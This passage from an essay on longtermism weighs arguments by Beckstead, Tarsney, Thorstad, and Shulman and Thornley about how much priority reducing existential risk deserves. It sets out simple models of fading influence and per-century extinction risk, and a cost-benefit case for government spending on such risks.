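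3. If later generations handle those better, the future will probably be better.

Beckstead thinks that rejecting any of these steps for every feature of the world departs from elite common sense. So he objects to people who say they are suspending judgment but act as if their long-run effects were close to zero.

An expectation of zero need not be a claim to special knowledge, though he is right that anyone who acts is relying on some expectation. Someone who knows nothing about how a fair coin will land should expect to win nothing, on average, from an even bet. Education is different because there are good reasons to expect it to help, so the sceptic needs a reason to think that the help won't last.

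Beckstead also concedes that if anything we do has astronomical effects, many ordinary actions probably do too, because their consequences also spread through the future. A person who builds schools might then be doing much more for the far future than she intends. This weakens the case for giving existential risk special priority.

### How long an effect lasts

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines whether our influence fades faster than the future grows. He points out that some effects are easy to predict. If you shine a laser pointer at the sky, you can be fairly sure that in a billion years some photons will be travelling where they otherwise wouldn't have been. But that makes nobody's life better. A longtermist has to predict how a choice will change something valuable, such as whether just institutions exist. If S is that valuable state and O₁ and O₂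 are two options, our influence at time *t* is

|P(S at time *t*, given O₁) − P(S at time *t*, given O₂)|

Tarsney gives several reasons to expect this difference to shrink. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are made, and in Philip Tetlock's research political experts' accuracy fell towards chance within about five years. Small changes in a complex society may have large and unpredictable consequences. There are few historical examples of people correctly predicting the effects their choices would have centuries later. Yet this evidence covers short periods, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

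A reform's total benefit depends heavily on how fast its effect fades. If the effect halves every century, the total is only twice the first century's benefit, even if humanity lasts a billion years. If the number of people it could affect also grows as the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions, the total is still only 52 times the first century's benefit. But if the number of people is constant and the effect shrinks by just one part in a million each century, the total is a million times the first century's benefit.

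People who ignore the far future may therefore be extending an ordinary observation, that the effects of most actions die out, which would make their belief less peculiar than Beckstead suggests. But they can't be sure that every effect dies out quickly, and a 1% chance of the very slow rate is enough to make the expected benefit 10,000 times the first century's. For similar reasons, Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Such probabilities are a difficult basis for decisions, as the discussion of Karnofsky showed.

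Preventing extinction seems more promising than reforming schools, because a species that has died out stays extinct. But a humanity that survives this century could still die out in the next. David Thorstad builds an objection on this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

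*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

and removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds only *f* × *v*. For example, at a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk to 18% raises that to 4.1. At 2% a century the expectation is 49 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises it to 49.1. Either way, removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one extra century.

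The value of reducing existential risk becomes astronomical only if the danger falls steeply after this century and stays low. If each later century carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add an expected 2,000 centuries to humanity's future. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a fall. For instance, settling other planets might protect humanity from an asteroid, but it would do less against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

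Thorstad's objection does not weaken the cost-benefit case, because people alive now benefit from living out their own lives, whatever happens to their descendants. One extra century for billions of people is also very valuable. The objection mainly undermines the claim that reducing the risk is worth far more than anything else.

### People nearby and people who may never exist

Most people care more about their families and fellow citizens than about strangers, and few think this is a mistake. A longtermist can answer that future people are so numerous that they would outweigh everyone else even if each counted for a millionth as much. This answer works if partiality means discounting each stranger's interests. But many people seem to think there is a limit to what they owe strangers in total, however many strangers there are. Shulman and Thornley's calculation avoids this dispute because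 it starts from what people will pay for their own safety.

Many people also deny that anyone has a duty to create happy people. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child do no wrong to anyone, even if the child would have had a wonderful life. If so, failing to bring the 10²³ people in Bostrom's estimate into existence wrongs none of them. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which people tended to judge that creating happy people is good, and in the experiments on extinction, reminders of the future changed many people's answers. These results suggest some sympathy for the longtermist case, but someone can think it good to create happy people without thinking that their absence would be an overwhelming loss.

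### Precaution, spending and priority

Ordinary precaution against existential risk requires no departure from common sense. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, Shulman says that an asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs would hit the earth about once in a million centuries, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million. If 330 million American lives are valued at $7 million each, eliminating the risk would be worth about $23 million a year. NASA spent $150 million on its programme for near-earth objects in 2019. Few people consider that spending eccentric, though smaller asteroids justify some of it.

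To support a large increase in spending, people would have to change their minds about facts. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $120 per American per year. A voter who supports it has to believe that the risk is around 1% or 2% a decade, or somewhat lower if she accepts the generous inputs, and that the measures would work. She doesn't have to accept a new method, because American presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. The people Beckstead considers trustworthy would probably recognise the calculation and argue about the inputs.

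The same method can give future people as much weight as citizens want them to have. Shulman and Thornley propose counting what people would pay out of moral concern as well as what they would pay for their own safety. If Americans would each pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The refuges would save very few people in a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild civilisation.

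Giving existential risk priority over everything else would be a radical departure from common sense. Shulman and Thornley think a government that tried it might raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers not to develop risky technologies, and seal people in underground colonies. They expect that voters would soon remove such a government. They also think this approach would reduce risk little more than their own policy, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces risk by less. For example, if safer research and an early-warning system would each halve the danger from engineered pathogens, the first to be introduced would cut a 1% risk by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25.

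The case for prioritizing existential risk reduction depends on four claims: the future's value keeps growing with the number of people in it, the interests of future people can override the claims of people now alive, some effects of our actions will last, and the danger will fall after this century. If someone thinks each claim is 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is 24%. A strong longtermist can answer that 24% of an astronomical value is still astronomical. But accepting this answer means letting one uncertain argument outweigh every other consideration, which Karnofsky advises against.
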